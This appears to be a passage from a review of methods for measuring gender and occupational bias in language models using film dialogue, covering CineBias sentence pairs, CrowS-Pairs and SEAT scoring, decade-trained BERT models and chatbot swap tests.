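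Comparing a model's labels with a small sample of human labels would probably not reveal such differences, as Törnberg points out. A gap of one or two points is too small to show up in a few hundred lines, and the human annotators may share the stereotype. A swap test can show that the model's labels change with the name, and it needs no human labels.

A researcher could run the same kind of test on the hospital scene by changing Tom to Tina and asking a model whether Hale's line is biased against nurses in each version. The answer should stay the same, because the nurse's gender has no bearing on that question. If the question is whether the line is biased against women, the answer may reasonably change. Singh and colleagues include the speaker and the listener in their definition of bias, and "They fetch" may imply something about women when Hale, a male surgeon, says it to Tina but not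 when he says it to Tom. For questions about gender bias, researchers therefore need human labels for both versions of the scene before they can treat a change in the model's answer as an error.

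## Turning film lines into sentence pairs

To test a model with a biased line of dialogue, a researcher can write a second version about a different group and check which version the model scores as more likely. Rikanson's (2025) master's thesis, *Exploring Social Bias in Language Models through the Lens of Cinema*, used this method to build CineBias, a set of 1,012 sentence pairs from film subtitles. Three BERT-type models scored the stereotyped version as more likely in 61% to 66% of the pairs, about as often as on CrowS-Pairs, the test that supplied the method. However, neither set separates stereotypes well from other reasons a model might score one sentence higher.

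### From 2,000 lines to a handful

Rikanson used ChatGPT to choose 232 popular Hollywood films, about 70% of them from 2000 or later. The films are not a random sample, and many are comedies or films about identity, such as *Legally Blonde*, *Mrs Doubtfire* and *White Chicks*. The list also includes the French film *Amélie* and the German film *Downfall*, whose English subtitles are translations.

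A typical film has about 2,000 subtitle lines. A program kept the 300 or so that contained a keyword for one of nine kinds of bias, such as "wife", "Mexican" or "elderly". OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out about 40 lines that might express a bias, and a human annotator chose the clearest three to five. Rikanson then replaced the group word in each line by hand, pairing "women and machinery do not mix" with the same line about men.

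A final check removed 125 of 1,147 pairs. Rikanson also dropped two small categories, disability (two pairs) and socioeconomic status (eight pairs). The socioeconomic category in CrowS-Pairs includes occupation, so dropping it left CineBias with no category for jobs. Of the remaining 1,012 pairs, 681 concern gender, and the next largest category, nationality, has 84.

Some of the gender pairs do concern work, such as the line about machinery and another that mentions a 30-year-old executive "who devoted her life to her career". But the keyword lists are a poor way to find such lines. The list of male words includes "lawyer", "physician" and "CEO", which builds into the search a stereotype about who holds these jobs. None of the lists contains "nurse" or "surgeon". A filter that matches whole words would discard every line of the hospital scene, including Dr. Hale's "Nurses don't think".

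Using GPT-4o to help select the lines is a further weakness. The annotator saw only the lines GPT-4o had flagged, so any bias the model missed in the other 260 was left out, and Rikanson reports no check of those lines. CineBias therefore probably favours stereotypes that GPT-4o recognises easily, which would matter most if someone used the set to test GPT-4o itself. Rikanson also gives no figure for agreement between annotators. In the scripts that Singh and colleagues labelled, agreement on occupational bias was low.

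Several figures in the thesis are inconsistent. Rikanson gives 1,022 pairs after the last check but 1,012 in the finished set, probably because the first figure still includes the ten pairs from the dropped categories. The 148 pairs that needed editing are listed as 17% of the total, but they are 14.6% of it; 17% is their ratio to the 864 unedited pairs. A table of pairs per film covers 222 films, not 232, perhaps because ten films yielded no pairs.

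These slips do not affect the scores, but the table of pairs per film shows that the films contributed unevenly. About half supplied only one or two pairs each. If the table is right, the nine films with the most pairs supplied at least 214 in total, over a fifth of the set.

### The CrowS-Pairs score

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) uses a score designed for masked language models such as BERT, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Online workers wrote the 1,508 sentence pairs in the original test. For each pair, a worker wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group in the United States, then changed only the words that identify the group.

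Comparing the probabilities of two whole sentences would be misleading, because some names and group words are more common than others. A model may find "John ran into his old football friend" likelier than the same sentence about Shaniqua only because it has read "John" more often. Nangia and colleagues therefore score only the words that the two sentences share:

Score(S) = Σ log P(w | U without w, M; θ)

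Here S is one sentence of the pair, U is the set of words it shares with the other sentence, and M is the word or words that differ. The model's trained parameters are θ. The program hides one shared word w at a time, asks the model how probable that word is given all the others, and adds up the logarithms. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so a score closer to zero means a likelier sentence. The result for the whole test is

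CrowS-Pairs score = 100 × (pairs in which Score(S_more) > Score(S_less)) / (all pairs)

where S_more is the more stereotyped sentence and S_less the less stereotyped one. A score of 50% means that the model has no overall preference.

The line about machinery shows how this works. Suppose a model gives the shared words these invented probabilities, with the natural logarithms in brackets:

| Hidden word | "Women and machinery do not mix" | "Men and machinery do not mix" |
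|---|---|---|
| and | 0.60 (−0.51) | 0.60 (−0.51) |
| machinery | 0.02 (−3.91) | 0.04 (−3.22) |
| do | 0.70 (−0.36) | 0.70 (−0.36) |
| not | 0.90 (−0.11) | 0.50 (−0.69) |
| mix | 0.30 (−1.20) | 0.30 (−1.20) |
| Score | −6.09 | −5.98 |

The sentence about men has the higher score, so the pair counts as one in which the model did not favor the stereotype. But two effects that both fit the stereotype influence the scores. The model associates machinery with men, which raises the score of the sentence about men. It also gives "not" a higher probability when the sentence is about women, which raises the score of that sentence. The final percentage also does not reflect the size of the gap, so this near tie counts as much as a pair in which one sentence is a thousand times more likely.

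Another weakness is that when a model splits a rare word into pieces and only one piece is hidden, it can easily guess that piece from the rest of the word. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about groups in Goa, avoids this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word.

### Scores on film lines

Rikanson ran the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a model of the same type from 2019) and the newer ModernBERT on both sets of pairs.

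| Sentence pairs | Number | BERT | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 1,508 | 59.6% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, stereotypes only | 1,290 | 60.6% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| CineBias, all | 1,012 | 61.2% | 65.5% | 64.2% |
| CineBias, gender | 681 | 61.4% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| CineBias, race or colour | 82 | 51.2% | 73.2% | 62.2% |
| CineBias, religion | 31 | 58.1% | 61.3% | 67.7% |

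The second row is the fairest comparison with CineBias. It leaves out the CrowS-Pairs items in which the sentence about the disadvantaged group contradicts a stereotype.

Rikanson reports no margins of error. If the pairs were independent, the margin for the 681 gender pairs would be about 3.7 percentage points either way, which would put all three gender scores clearly above 50%. For the 31 religion pairs it would be about 17 points, so BERT's true score could be anywhere from 41% to 75%. The real margins are wider because pairs from the same film share writers and subject matter.

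Nangia and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large, the version Rikanson used, scored 57.3% on the 262 gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs. It scored 6.3 points higher on the film pairs, but chance alone could produce a difference of about 7 points with samples of these sizes. These results therefore do not show that film lines bring out more gender bias than sentences written for a test.

Rikanson concludes that CineBias measures bias effectively because its overall scores are similar to those from CrowS-Pairs. This is weak evidence, because the scores average over different mixes of categories. Gender makes up 67% of CineBias but only 17% of CrowS-Pairs, where the largest category is race.

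A better check compares how two tests rank many models. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, compared the rankings from the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, using 19 versions of BERT and similar models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.33. It rose to 0.45 after they corrected faulty pairs, and to 0.67 after they gave equal weight to stereotypes about personality, attitudes, roles and appearance. The mix of stereotypes therefore strongly affects which models look most biased. The two tests agreed least on roles and behaviours (0.30), the category that includes occupations.

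Three models are too few for such a check of CineBias. Even these three rank differently on the two benchmarks, with ModernBERT scoring highest on CrowS-Pairs and RoBERTa on CineBias.

### What the swapped words change

The score counts any preference for S_more as a preference for a stereotype, but a swap can make a sentence less likely for other reasons. One CineBias line, presumably from *Schindler's List*, is "The Jewish worker's salary, you pay it directly to the SS". Rikanson changed "the SS" to "the company" and wrote a second version about a Buddhist worker. The original line describes forced labour under the Nazis. A model could prefer the version about the Jewish worker because its training data covers that history, or because the phrase "Buddhist worker" is rare in that data.

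Another character thinks that "Alan is probably a homosexual by the look of his jumper". This is a stereotype, but the version with "heterosexual" is also odd because people seldom remark on someone being heterosexual. A model that has learned only this habit of speech may score as biased.

Sentence pairs also leave out the context of the film. In one pair, an employee of True Directions offers to help people understand "the reasons behind homosexual tendencies and how to heal them". True Directions is the camp in *But I'm a Cheerleader*, which satirizes attempts to make gay teenagers straight and mocks the people who run the camp. A model that assigns the line a high probability may simply have learned how such people talk.

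Some edits also make the dialogue less natural. A salesman's boast about a customer who "let simple math get his ass into a brand-new car" became "made simple math to get a brand-new car". Another pair changes "he's" to "she's" in a line about a funny man with long hair. Rikanson classifies this pair as physical appearance, although only the gender changes. Long hair fits the usual stereotype of women better, so the original line may be less stereotyped than the edited one.

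The film's own wording normally serves as S_more, so anything that makes a model prefer the original line raises the model's bias score. The model may have memorised the line, or the writer may have chosen words that fit together well. A researcher could measure this effect by changing a neutral word in unbiased lines from the same films, such as "Tuesday" to "Thursday". If a model preferred the original in 58% of those pairs, stereotypes might explain little of a 61% bias score.

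### Objections to sentence pairs

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined a sample of 100 pairs from CrowS-Pairs and judged only about 3% free of faults. In one pair, "Vince was poor so he had very little money" becomes a contradiction when "rich" replaces "poor". In another, a construction worker's wheelbarrow gets stuck in gravel in one sentence and a wheelchair does in the other, which mostly tests whether the model knows what builders use. The CrowS-Pairs team now warns on its code page that the data may not be a good indicator of social bias.

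Some faulty pairs can be repaired. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar started with 210 gender pairs from CrowS-Pairs and still had 187 after editing some, splitting others in two and removing the worst.

Film lines avoid some of these problems. Nobody asked the screenwriters for a stereotype, and professional dialogue has fewer spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences than text by hurried online workers. CineBias also aims to change only one word in each pair, while some CrowS-Pairs items change several. But only one sentence in each pair comes from a film. Rikanson wrote the other, which can be as illogical or unnatural as the sentences Blodgett and colleagues criticised.

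Other objections concern the scoring and would remain even with better sentences. Blodgett and colleagues point out that the score ranks two sentences but does not measure whether the model would ever produce either. It also gives every pair equal weight, however harmful the stereotype. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, question the target of 50%, since people would probably call someone biased for preferring the stereotyped sentence half the time.

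Pikuliak and colleagues also tested whether stereotypes affect the score. For a pair such as "Women/Men are really weak", they made a control pair by replacing "weak" with "strong". If a model prefers the sentence about women because of the stereotype, it should lose that preference in the control pair. But the scores of the original and control pairs were positively correlated, at 0.52 to 0.89 across five sets of sentences. Much of the score must therefore come from something other than the stereotype, such as a tendency to link certain words with women.

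Stereotypes do seem to have some effect. When Pikuliak and colleagues applied the CrowS-Pairs method to gender sentences from StereoSet, RoBERTa-base preferred the version about the stereotyped group in 61% of the original pairs and 44% of the control pairs, each with a margin of error of about 6 points. On the gender sentences from CrowS-Pairs, the figures were 58% and 48%, with margins of about 12 points, so that difference could be due to chance.

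They propose a measure that uses all four sentences at once:

f = [log P(weak | women) − log P(strong | women)] − [log P(weak | men) − log P(strong | men)]

P(weak | women) is the probability of "weak" in the sentence about women, and the other terms work the same way. If the model favours "weak" over "strong" equally for both groups, the two brackets cancel and f is zero. A positive f means the model links weakness more closely with women. On the StereoSet gender sentences, f and the CrowS-Pairs method gave the same direction of bias in only 59% of cases.

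This extra control requires the researcher to write three more sentences for each film line. If the film supplies "women and machinery do not mix", one of the three has to be a sentence in which women and machinery do mix. Pikuliak and colleagues regard even f as unreliable, because changing the tense of a Slovak sentence often reversed its result. They recommend instead testing models on the tasks people use them for.

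### The Estonian trial

Subtitles exist in many languages, so Rikanson tried the method on Estonian, using 53 of the films that had supplied the most pairs in English. Searching the Estonian subtitles with translated keyword lists yielded 241 pairs, 60% of them about gender. Only 22 pairs needed further editing.

Estonian uses one pronoun, "tema", for both "he" and "she", so a line like "He kept emotions aside" has no gendered word to swap. A line needs a noun such as "man" or "wife" to be usable. The trial could therefore test stereotypes attached to nouns but not those that English expresses through pronouns. In Slovak, by contrast, verbs and adjectives change with the gender of the person, so swapping "women" for "men" alters many other words and leaves fewer shared ones to score.

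EstBERT, an Estonian version of BERT, scored 54.8% overall and 55.2% on gender. With 241 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the overall score is consistent with no preference. The score also doesn't show that EstBERT is less biased than the English models, because EstBERT predicts only 39.6% of hidden words correctly, and a model that is weak in a language may choose between two sentences almost at random. *AmchiBias* checks for this by testing whether the model can tell meaningful sentences from meaningless ones.

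The stereotypes were also mostly American, because the subtitles are translations. Rikanson notes that jokes about red hair, for example, have no real equivalent in Estonia. A test of Estonian stereotypes would need Estonian films, or at least keyword lists written for Estonia.

### Scoring a chat model

Rikanson tested only masked models and left chat models such as GPT-4o to future work. The formula does not carry over directly, because chat models predict each word only from the words before it, rather than from the words on both sides. Nangia and colleagues knew of no practical way to adapt their score to such models.

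Researchers usually add up the probabilities of all the words in order instead. *MASCRDM* (2026) gives the formula as

S(x) = Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

where x_t is the word at position t and x_<t stands for all the words before it. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) uses the same approach and also reports the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities, which preserves the size of the preference. *AfriStereo* (2025), a test of African stereotypes, adds a check on whether the average preference could be due to chance.

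This sum includes the swapped word, so it brings back the problem that Nangia and colleagues set out to avoid. A model may score the sentence about John higher because "John" is a common name. A researcher could instead add up the scores of only the shared words that follow the swapped word. That works for the line about machinery, where every shared word comes after "women" or "men", but it fails for "He only likes her because she's young", where only the full stop follows the swapped word.

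Companies that offer chat models do not always reveal these probabilities, so some researchers ask the model a question instead. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes a test in which models were given both sentences of a CrowS-Pairs item and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. The order could matter a great deal. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, one model picked the stereotyped sentence with an average probability of 0.35 when it came first and 0.94 when it came second. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the figures were 0.83 and 0.81. Researchers using this method therefore need to present every pair in both orders and average the results.

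*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* treats a high average as a preference for stereotypes. But the model's task is to identify the stereotype, so a high average may only mean that it answers correctly. Like other detection tasks, this one does not show whether the model's own writing is free of stereotypes.

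## Training a model on film dialogue and measuring the change

CineBias gives film lines to models that are already trained. Researchers can also train a model on film dialogue and measure which of its associations change. One study found that models trained on films from the 1910s and 1920s link men with careers, maths and science more strongly than models trained on later films. However, the difference may be due to chance or to differences in the amount of text from each decade, and it is weak evidence about present-day assistants.

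### Film dialogue beside other training text

In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) used automatic detectors to compare four collections that researchers had trained chatbots on: the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus, Twitter conversations, political discussions on Reddit and technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

| Collection | Bias score (0 to 3) | Hate speech | Offensive language | Sentiment (−1 to 1) |
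|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell Movie-Dialogs | 0.162 | 0.66% | 2.28% | 0.087 |
| Twitter | 0.155 | 0.63% | 3.63% | 0.400 |
| Reddit Politics | 0.146 | 2.38% | 4.50% | −0.178 |
| Ubuntu | 0.068 | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.291 |

By these measures, film dialogue is not unusually bad training text. It has the highest bias score, but that score is only 0.007 above Twitter's on a three-point scale, and it contains less offensive language than Twitter or Reddit.

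The detectors do not measure gender bias. The bias score concerns wording that reveals a point of view on any subject. Henderson and colleagues also had to correct mistakes by the hate speech detector, such as flagging "killing a process", a programmer's term for stopping a program. Dr. Hale's "Nurses don't think" contains no slur or swear word, so the hate speech and offensive language detectors would probably both miss it.

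Figures for a collection also don't determine what a model trained on it will write. Henderson and colleagues trained a chatbot called HRED on the Twitter conversations. Its replies were offensive 0.21% of the time when it searched for the most probable reply, and 4.06% of the time when it picked replies at random according to their probability.

They did not repeat this experiment with films, and their only test of job titles used a model trained on news text. Of the gendered words that model wrote, 75% were male after a job stereotyped as male and 72% were male after a job stereotyped as female.

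### Further training on subtitles

Bertsch and colleagues trained BERT further on OpenSubtitles, using its original task of predicting hidden words, and call the result FilmBERT. Subtitles rarely identify the speakers, so FilmBERT can learn how characters talk about women and men but hardly anything about how they treat each other.

Their first test measured sentiment. BERT and FilmBERT completed sentences such as "the lesbian person in a wheelchair feels ___". The researchers put each predicted word into a sentence about "the person", so that the words for gender and disability could not affect the score, and used a program to rate how positive the new sentence was. After film training, the completions about gender became slightly more positive, rising from −0.0021 to 0.0006 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the researchers had expected them to become more negative.

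That change is statistically significant but tiny. In the control sentences, which mention neither gender nor disability, the average rose more, from −0.0027 to 0.0043. This rise could be due to chance, since there are only 14 control sentences, but it means the test provides no evidence that film training affected sentences about gender in particular.

Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the method does not suit film dialogue. Characters seldom state their gender or disability aloud, because the audience can see who they are. The test used labels such as "intersex" and "polygender", which are rare in dialogue, though gendered words such as "she" and "mom" are common. Further training may erase what BERT had learned about these labels. For "the asexual person with dyslexia leads ___", BERT's suggestions included "suicide" and "panic", while FilmBERT suggested "us", "today" and "mr". FilmBERT's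 answers are less negative, but they also seem unrelated to the person described.

### The Sentence Encoder Association Test

For the rest of the study, Bertsch and colleagues used the Sentence Encoder (or Embedding) Association Test (SEAT), which May, Wang and colleagues introduced in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019). A model such as BERT represents each sentence as a vector, a long list of numbers. SEAT compares vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

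To test whether a model links men with careers and women with family, the researcher puts names and other words into plain sentences such as "This is John" and "This is an office". Let X be the sentences with men's names, Y those with women's names, A the career sentences and B the family sentences. For each name sentence w, the program calculates

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where the first mean covers every sentence a in A and the second every sentence b in B. The result is positive if the name is closer to the career words. The effect size is then

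d = [mean s(x, A, B) − mean s(y, A, B)] / standard deviation of s

The two means are taken over the sentences x in X and y in Y, and the standard deviation is taken over all the sentences in both sets. When d is positive, men's names are closer to career words, relative to family words, than women's names are.

Here is a small example with invented similarities and one sentence per name:

| Name | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | s |
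|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Paul | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Amy | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Lisa | 0.57 | 0.61 | −0.04 |

The men's names average 0.04 and the women's −0.02, a difference of 0.06. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.042, so d is about 1.4. This is a large effect size, although the similarities differ very little. Because d divides the difference by the spread among the names, it does not measure how much the association would affect what a model writes.

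To check whether chance could explain the result, the program divides the same names into two equal groups in every possible way, or in a large random sample of ways. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Four names can form the two groups in six ways, and only the real division gives a difference this large, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. The result is not significant because there are so few names.

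The test is one-sided, so a reversed association is never significant, however strong. It also counts the eight sentences containing each name as separate evidence, which makes small effects look more reliable than they are.

### Eleven decades of film

Bertsch and colleagues ran six gender tests on each of their eleven decade models. The tests compare career with family, maths with the arts, and science with the arts, using gendered words such as "woman" in one version of each comparison and first names in the other.

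The first row of the table comes from *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021). They tested BERT base uncased. Bertsch and colleagues used the same version for their sentiment test and probably for the decade models too. The other scores are from Bertsch and colleagues, and the last column is the mean of the six test scores.

| Model | Career, words | Career, names | Maths, words | Maths, names | Science, words | Science, names | Mean |
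|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No film training | 0.09 | 0.93 | −0.12 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 1910s | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 1920s | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 1930s | −0.05 | 0.00 | −1.10 | −0.21 | −0.73 | 0.08 | −0.34 |
| 1940s | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.06 | −0.07 | −0.22 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 1950s | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
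| 1960s | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 1970s | −0.48 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.31 | 0.00 |
| 1980s | 0.07 | −0.18 | −0.70 | 0.12 | 0.36 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| 1990s | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.72 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2000s | 0.10 | 0.57 | −0.07 | −0.60 | −0.23 | −0.65 | −0.15 |
| 2010s | 0.53 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.08 | −0.23 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In both the 1910s and the 1920s, five of the six associations are significant. Judging by size, the exceptions are probably maths with gendered words in the 1910s (0.07) and career with names in the 1920s (0.28). From the 1930s on, Bertsch and colleagues find fewer and mostly weaker associations. They interpret this as a sign that society, and film with it, now links professions and subjects less closely with gender.

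The scores drop sharply in the 1930s, recover until the 1960s and then hover around zero, rather than declining steadily. The link between gendered words and careers is equally strong in the 1910s and 2010s models (0.53). The largest effect in the table, −1.10 in the 1930s, links women with maths.

Bertsch and colleagues call the link between women's names and family the most persistent of these associations because it reappears strongly in the 2000s. It is persistent only compared with the other five associations. It exceeds 0.4 in four of the eleven film models, while each of the others does so in two or three, but it is absent in the 1930s and slightly reversed in the 1980s.

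### Whether film training added bias

Bertsch and colleagues conclude that training BERT on film dialogue adds bias. They rely on the claim that the original BERT shows no significant gender association, citing May and colleagues. But that study's main results are for a larger version of BERT, and even in that version one of the gender tests, on maths and the arts, found a significant association (p = 0.00001).

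Meade and colleagues found that four of the six associations were significant in BERT base uncased. If the decade models started from that version, training on film dialogue left the mean score about the same for the 1920s model and lowered it for every other decade.

The two sets of scores may not be fully comparable. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, found that the same copy of BERT often gives different SEAT results depending on how the researcher extracts the vectors. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) traced some inconsistencies between published bias scores to design choices and programming errors. Running the original BERT through the same code as the decade models would show whether the two sets are comparable.

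Even a real increase in bias after training on film dialogue would not prove that the dialogue caused it. Meade and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 further on Wikipedia sentences in which they had swapped words such as "he" and "she" to balance the genders. This should have reduced gender bias, but the average absolute size of the six SEAT effects rose from 0.62 to 0.72 in BERT and from 0.11 to 0.48 in GPT-2. Further training can therefore raise SEAT scores even when the new text is balanced, so a study of films needs a control model trained on the same amount of other text.

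### Explaining the break around 1930

Bertsch and colleagues suggest two causes for the drop in the 1930s. One is the arrival of sound, which brought much more dialogue. The other is the Hays Code, a set of moral rules that Hollywood producers adopted in 1930 and enforced from 1934 to the mid-1950s. Bertsch and colleagues argue that films stopped discussing women's roles outside the home because the Code discouraged social commentary.

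Sound changed both the kind and the amount of text, but it is unclear why more dialogue should weaken stereotypes. The Code fits the recovery in the 1960s but not the fall to zero in the 1970s. It could also have strengthened stereotypes, since a model trained on films that keep women at home is more likely to link women with family. Neither sound nor the Code explains why the 1930s model links women with maths.

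Women were also writing a smaller share of films. According to the American Film Institute, they had writing credits on 27.5% of feature films from 1910 to 1930 but only 12.2% from 1931 to 1993. If women write fewer stereotypes about women than men do, this drop should have raised the scores after 1930.

The amount of text may explain more. Bertsch and colleagues do not report how many films or words each decade supplied. Silent films have few words, so the models for the 1910s and 1920s may have had too little text to move far from the original BERT. Their mean scores (0.47 and 0.59) are close to the score of 0.58 for BERT without film training, based on Meade and colleagues' figures. If so, the break came when there was enough film text to overwrite BERT's earlier associations.

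The individual tests support this only partly. The 1910s model, like the original BERT, scores near zero on maths with gendered words and high on career with names. But the 1920s model has its highest score on career with gendered words, where the original scores only 0.09.

Chance is another possible cause, because there is only one model per decade. Aribandi and colleagues trained five copies of BERT in each of two sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial values and the order of the training text. On some SEAT tests, copies of the same size gave opposite results, although they performed almost equally well on ordinary language tasks.

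*The MultiBERTs* (2021) found a similar problem with a test of whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype. Scores averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.11 between copies of the model. Most of this variation came from the copies' original training runs.

The decade models should vary less than these copies, because they presumably all started from the same BERT model. Five significant results in each of two neighbouring decades are also unlikely to be just noise. But the six tests share names and words, so they are not independent, and May and colleagues warn against using the number of significant results or the average effect size as an absolute measure of bias. A stronger study would train several models per decade on equal amounts of text, and others on random mixtures of decades to measure how much the scores vary for reasons other than the period.

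### Equal numbers of films

Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell (2021), in *Gender Bias, Social Bias and Representation*, used subtitles from 100 top-grossing Hollywood films per decade from 1950 to 2020, and the same number from Bollywood, the Hindi film industry in Mumbai. They trained copies of BERT on older and newer films and had them fill in missing words in sentences about women and men. For women, the top answers from the model trained on Hollywood films of the 1950s and 1960s included "slave", "servant" and "nurse". The model trained on films since 2000 ranked "lawyer" and "doctor" above "nurse", but still suggested "secretary" and "prostitute".

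They then measured how strongly film dialogue links men with jobs such as "architect" and "pilot" and women with jobs such as "nurse" and "librarian". They used the older word-level version of SEAT, with word vectors learned from the subtitles alone, so nothing BERT had learned earlier could affect the result. The Hollywood scores fell slightly, from 0.456 for 1950–1969 to 0.443 for 1970–1999 and 0.410 since 2000.

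This decline is too small to be convincing. In a separate comparison, Khadilkar and colleagues give Hollywood a score of 0.504, higher than its score in any of the three periods. This suggests that the choice or amount of text can shift the score by as much as the decline.

Genre made a much larger difference. Among Hollywood films since 1990, action films scored 0.591 and romances 0.079. A change in the mix of genres could therefore look like a change in attitudes.

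### From a film corpus to an assistant

This design can reveal differences between collections that a count of biased lines would miss, but it detects only associations with words that occur in the text. Bertsch and colleagues found less evidence of racial stereotypes in models trained on films from before the 1960s. They warn that those films probably used slurs instead of terms such as "African American", so the models learned nothing about the terms in the test. May and colleagues note that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that a model is free of it.

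Larger models can answer questions about words that never appear in the new text, which creates a different problem. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on bestselling novels from each decade and had them complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". With Llama 3 70B, the CEO was a woman in 4 of the 1950s model's 50 answers (8%) and 11 of the 2010s model's 50 (22%), an increase about as large as chance could plausibly produce.

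Madhusudan and colleagues also report that "CEO" does not occur in their novels from the 1950s. The model can still give an answer, which they see as an advantage over word counts. But the model must have learned about CEOs in its original training, so the 8% reflects both that training and the novels.

Film dialogue makes up only a small part of an assistant's initial training data, and developers then train the model further. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* measured how three later stages changed one model's behaviour when a prompt gave a person's job but not their gender. The first stage trained the model on examples of good answers, the second on preferences between answers, and the third on rewards for answers that a program can check.

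The odds that the model made the person a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage as before it, 2.77 times as high after the second and 3.14 times as high after the third, all relative to the original model. If the original model had chosen a woman in 30% of cases, the final one would do so in about 57%. For all but the most male-dominated jobs, the model chose women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest. Tests run before and after these stages could therefore give opposite results for the same job, with too few women before and too many after.

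SEAT may not work on a chat model. Meade and colleagues ran it on GPT-2, which predicts the next word as chat models do, and found no significant gender association. Yet GPT-2 preferred the stereotyped answer in 62.7% of StereoSet's gender items, slightly more often than BERT (60.3%). To measure how films affect an assistant, a developer would need to train two copies from scratch, one with film text and one without. The developer would then put both through the same later training stages and compare what they write.

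## Testing a conversational model with scripted scenes

A more direct test is to give a conversational model the opening lines of a scene, change a character's gender or job, and compare the replies. This is closer to how chat models are normally used than scoring sentence pairs is, because the model writes the next turn. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test of a current chat model using film scenes, so a researcher would have to combine methods developed for other kinds of text.

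### Current tests that come close

Kazemi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and seven other models write new films and other media, but did not have them continue existing scenes. Chi and colleagues used real scripts, but their film characters answered survey questions instead of talking to each other.

*DyMT-ESB* (2026) tests longer conversations. GPT-4o-mini played the user in conversations of five or ten turns with six models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The conversations started from 240 stereotypes, which came from an earlier benchmark, not from scripts. The stereotypes covered six categories, including gender but not occupation.

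*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) uses everyday requests as swap tests. In one, an account manager has to apologise to a client for a service outage. The manager is described as male in one version and female in the other. These requests resemble what people ask an assistant, but they have no second character who could insult or obey the first.

Current models write differently depending on gender in at least one related task. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares persuasive messages and arguments that 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrote under female and male versions of the same instructions. All 13 showed stereotypical differences. Film scenes might well produce differences too, but it is unknown how large they would be.

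### What early chatbot tests found

A conversational model can respond to the gender of the person it is talking about, the person it is talking to, or the character it is playing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the first of these in *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*. They trained one small chatbot on Twitter conversations and another on a dataset called "Reddit movie dialogue", which consists of posts from a film forum on Reddit, not scripts, and so shows how people talk about films. The researchers then gave each chatbot 30,000 pairs of messages that differed only in gendered words such as "he" and "she".

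| Replies | Twitter, male version | Twitter, female version | Reddit, male version | Reddit, female version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 17.5% | 22.3% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| Positive | 12.2% | 4.6% | 0.34% | 0.24% |
| Negative | 0.37% | 1.87% | 0.05% | 0.18% |
| Career words per reply | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.202 | 0.138 |
| Family words per reply | 0.032 | 0.150 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |

Every difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, but some are based on very few words. The Reddit chatbot's 60,000 replies contained only about 34 family words, 11 in the male versions and 23 in the female ones.

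The attempts to remove the bias revealed a weakness of the test. One method made the Reddit chatbot give almost the same reply to both versions of a message. The chatbot then passed as fair because the rate of offensive replies was the same for each gender, at 48.1%. The original chatbot had been unfair, but it gave offensive replies only about half as often. A study of scripted scenes should therefore report the rate of offensive replies to each version of a scene as well as the difference between the rates.

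In *Hi, my name is Martha*, Smith and Williams (2021) tested whether a speaker's name changes a conversation. They had two copies of Facebook's BlenderBot chatbot talk to each other for 12 turns. The first speaker always opened with "Hi! My name is" and one of 383 names. Words such as "mom", "mall" and "waitress" were more common after a woman's name, and "salesman", "finance" and "accountant" after a man's.

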